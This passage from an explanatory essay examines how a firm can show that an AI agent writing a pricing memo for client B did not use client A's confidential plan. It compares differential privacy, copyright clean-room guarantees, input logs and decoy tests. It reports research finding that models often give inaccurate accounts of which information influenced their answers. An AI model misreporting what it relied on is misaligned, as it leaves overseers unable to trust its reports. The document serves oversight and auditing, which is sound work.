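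The allowances add up over the hundreds of tokens in a memo. Thareja and colleagues paraphrased court cases containing names, dates and other private details, writing up to 900 tokens for each. Their total ε was between 16 and 66. Even at 16, the private text could make some outputs almost nine million times as likely without violating the definition, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

The protection was better than that in practice. An attacker had to pick the right detail from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The best attack succeeded 63 percent of the time on ordinary paraphrases and 27 to 29 percent of the time on those from DP-Fusion. It also succeeded 29 percent of the time when the model never saw the private details, because the surrounding text gave clues to them, just as public filings can give clues to A's plan.

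DP-Fusion also gained little from reading the private text. By the paper's measure, its output preserved the original only slightly better than deleting the sensitive words did. It needs an extra pass through the model for each group of sensitive text. It also protects only text marked as sensitive, and standard software for finding personal details missed 3.9 percent of them.

*DP-MIND* (2026) extends differential privacy to contexts of a million tokens by adding noise to one chunk at a time and carrying a short memory forward. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) reports that few methods address leaks that build up over a whole session, and that those methods are the least mature. For B's memo, the firm can make ε zero by leaving A's plan out. Differential privacy is more useful for tasks that legitimately need confidential data, such as reporting an average across many clients.

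### Guarantees against copying

Researchers have also sought mathematical guarantees that a model won't infringe the copyright in its training data. *Near access-freeness*, proposed by Vyas, Kakade and Barak in 2023, compares a model with a "safe" model trained without a particular work. The real model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2^*k* times as likely as it would be from the safe model. If the safe model has almost no chance of reproducing the work, the real model shouldn't have much chance either.

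*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that such a model can still copy works word for word. One proof concerns the main method for building these models, which trains two models on separate halves of the data, so that a work that appears only once is in only one half. For each possible output, the method takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they total 1. This is supposed to remove anything that only one model has seen.

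But suppose the first model has memorised a poem and always outputs it when asked for a poem on that theme. The second model has never seen the poem and assigns it a probability of one in a billion. The lower of the two probabilities is then one in a billion for the poem and zero for every other text, so after scaling, the combined model outputs the poem every time. This doesn't violate the method's guarantee, because the limit *k* can vary with the prompt and is very large for this one.

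Fixing *k* for all prompts isn't enough, because users can ask more than one question. Cohen constructs a model that meets the definition for any fixed *k*, however small, but leaks a little of its training data with each answer. A user who knows nothing about the data can almost certainly reconstruct all of it by asking enough questions.

Cohen's replacement is based on clean-room software development. For each copyrighted work, it considers a hypothetical model retrained without that work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless at level β if, with this retrained model, they would produce something substantially similar to the excluded work with probability at most β. The same limit applies to works that were never in the training data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who is blameless at level β would copy any protected work with probability at most κ when using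 the real model. The user may ask any number of questions and may already know the ideas in the work.

He proves that differentially private training satisfies this definition if the data is "golden", meaning that no more than one item derives from any one copyrighted work. The condition is necessary for the proof because differential privacy limits the effect of a single item. If a dataset contains fifty copies of a photograph, removing one leaves the model almost as able to reproduce it. For a golden dataset that draws on *N* copyrighted works, the theorem gives

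κ = (e^ε *N* + 1)β + *N*δ

If *N* is 10,000, ε is 1 and δ is zero, a user would need a β of about one in 2.7 million to keep the risk of copying below 1 percent. With 200,000 works and ε = 5, β would have to be about one in three billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but acknowledges that nobody can check this, not even the user. He also thinks it is hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a leading model from scratch, though one with tens of thousands of items might be feasible for fine-tuning.

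Even a perfect guarantee of this kind wouldn't protect A's plan. It limits the chance that an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and the memo "raise prices in March" isn't similar to a twenty-page plan in the copyright sense. Like copyright law, Cohen's definition doesn't restrict the use of ideas, and A's secret is an idea. The guarantee also concerns training data, while A's plan was in the agent's context.

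Differential privacy, which the proof uses, is more relevant to secrecy than the copyright result because it limits one document's effect on every possible output, including advice. But the same warning about duplicates applies. If A's plan also appears in emails, slides and meeting notes, limiting one document's influence doesn't limit the plan's influence.

### Asking the model what it used

The easiest evidence to get is the model's own statement, such as a final line that reads "relied on: none". In tests of eleven leading models by Zhou and colleagues, this line was little better than guessing. Each model's score averaged how often it listed a suggestion that had changed its answer and how often it correctly left out one that hadn't. Guessing would score 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

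Some models hardly ever credited a suggestion, so users could learn nothing from a missing credit. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer and 23 percent of those where it hadn't. A missing credit from GPT-5.5 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.77, or 0.58, for the suggestion having changed the answer. A user who began with even odds that it had should still put the chance at 37 percent after seeing no credit.

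Zhou and colleagues ran smaller open models with and without each piece of information, then trained them to report whether it had changed their answers. The models' scores on these reports rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. With Qwen3-8B, a 50 percent chance that a suggestion had influenced the answer would fall to about 14 percent if the model didn't credit the suggestion. But the training barely helped with information in the system prompt, where deployers often put an agent's saved memories. The tests also used questions with short answers, and a business memo can show influence in many more ways.

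Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute. In the same study, a model trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 on that reasoning, still missing a fifth of the influential suggestions, while its final answers remained at 0.50. An agent's admission that it used the plan is worth investigating, but the firm should give a denial about as much weight as a court would give an employee's unsupported denial. It should also keep such statements away from B, since "I did not rely on client A's price plan" reveals that the plan exists.

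### Comparing the evidence

| Proof | What it assumes | Cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of clean inputs, with a second log | The logs cover every route, and the two record-keepers don't collude | Moderate: storage, separate sessions, help from the provider | Conversations between people; what the model learned in training |
| Hardware attestation | The hardware is sound and someone has checked the code | High for a whole agent, lower for the program that loads files | Whether the approved code received clean data |
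| Decoy test of the wall | The test copy matches the real system | Moderate: a full copy of the system | Routes that the test did not use |
| Decoy reruns of an exposed agent | The runs are independent and the decoys realistic | Hundreds or thousands of runs for each task | Other secrets, tasks and model versions; small effects |
| Context attribution | The method is accurate and duplicates are removed together | From a few model calls to several hundred | Missed sources and interactions between documents |
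| Differential privacy | Someone has marked all the sensitive text | Extra model calls and less useful answers | The influence that ε still permits |
| Copyright clean-room guarantee | Golden data and a blameless user | Very high: private training and careful curation | Ideas and facts can still pass |
| The model's own account | The model can tell what influenced it | Almost none | Nearly all of the original doubt, for most models |

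The firm should create the record while it does the work, since nobody can reconstruct a missing input log afterwards. An invented record for B's memo might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Pricing memo to B, sent 12 February; hash of the exact text |
| Request | B's email of 9 February, unedited; hash |
| Instructions | Standard pricing brief, version 6, dated 3 November; author has never worked for a competitor of B |
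| Documents | 14 files from B and 22 public filings, each with its source, hash and time of opening |
| Selection | Software chose the files by client folder and industry code |
| Memory and caches | None loaded |
| Tools and network | B's folder and the public filings database only; two blocked requests, listed separately |
| Model | Exact version, date its training ended, settings and random seed |
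| Drafts | One requested and one written; the scheduling program chose the seed |
| Approval | Named partner who has never worked for a competitor of B; no changes |
| Second log | Provider's signed receipts for all 31 model calls; all match |
| Wall test | Decoy test on 11 February; inputs identical |
| Known gaps | Provider's training data not inspected; staff conversations not recorded |

This record doesn't mention A, so the firm can show it to B. A separate sealed record should contain the hash of A's plan, the date the firm received the plan, and the names of everyone who has had access to it. An independent expert can compare the two records and confirm, for example, that the firm wrote the standard brief before A's plan arrived, without telling B that A had a plan.
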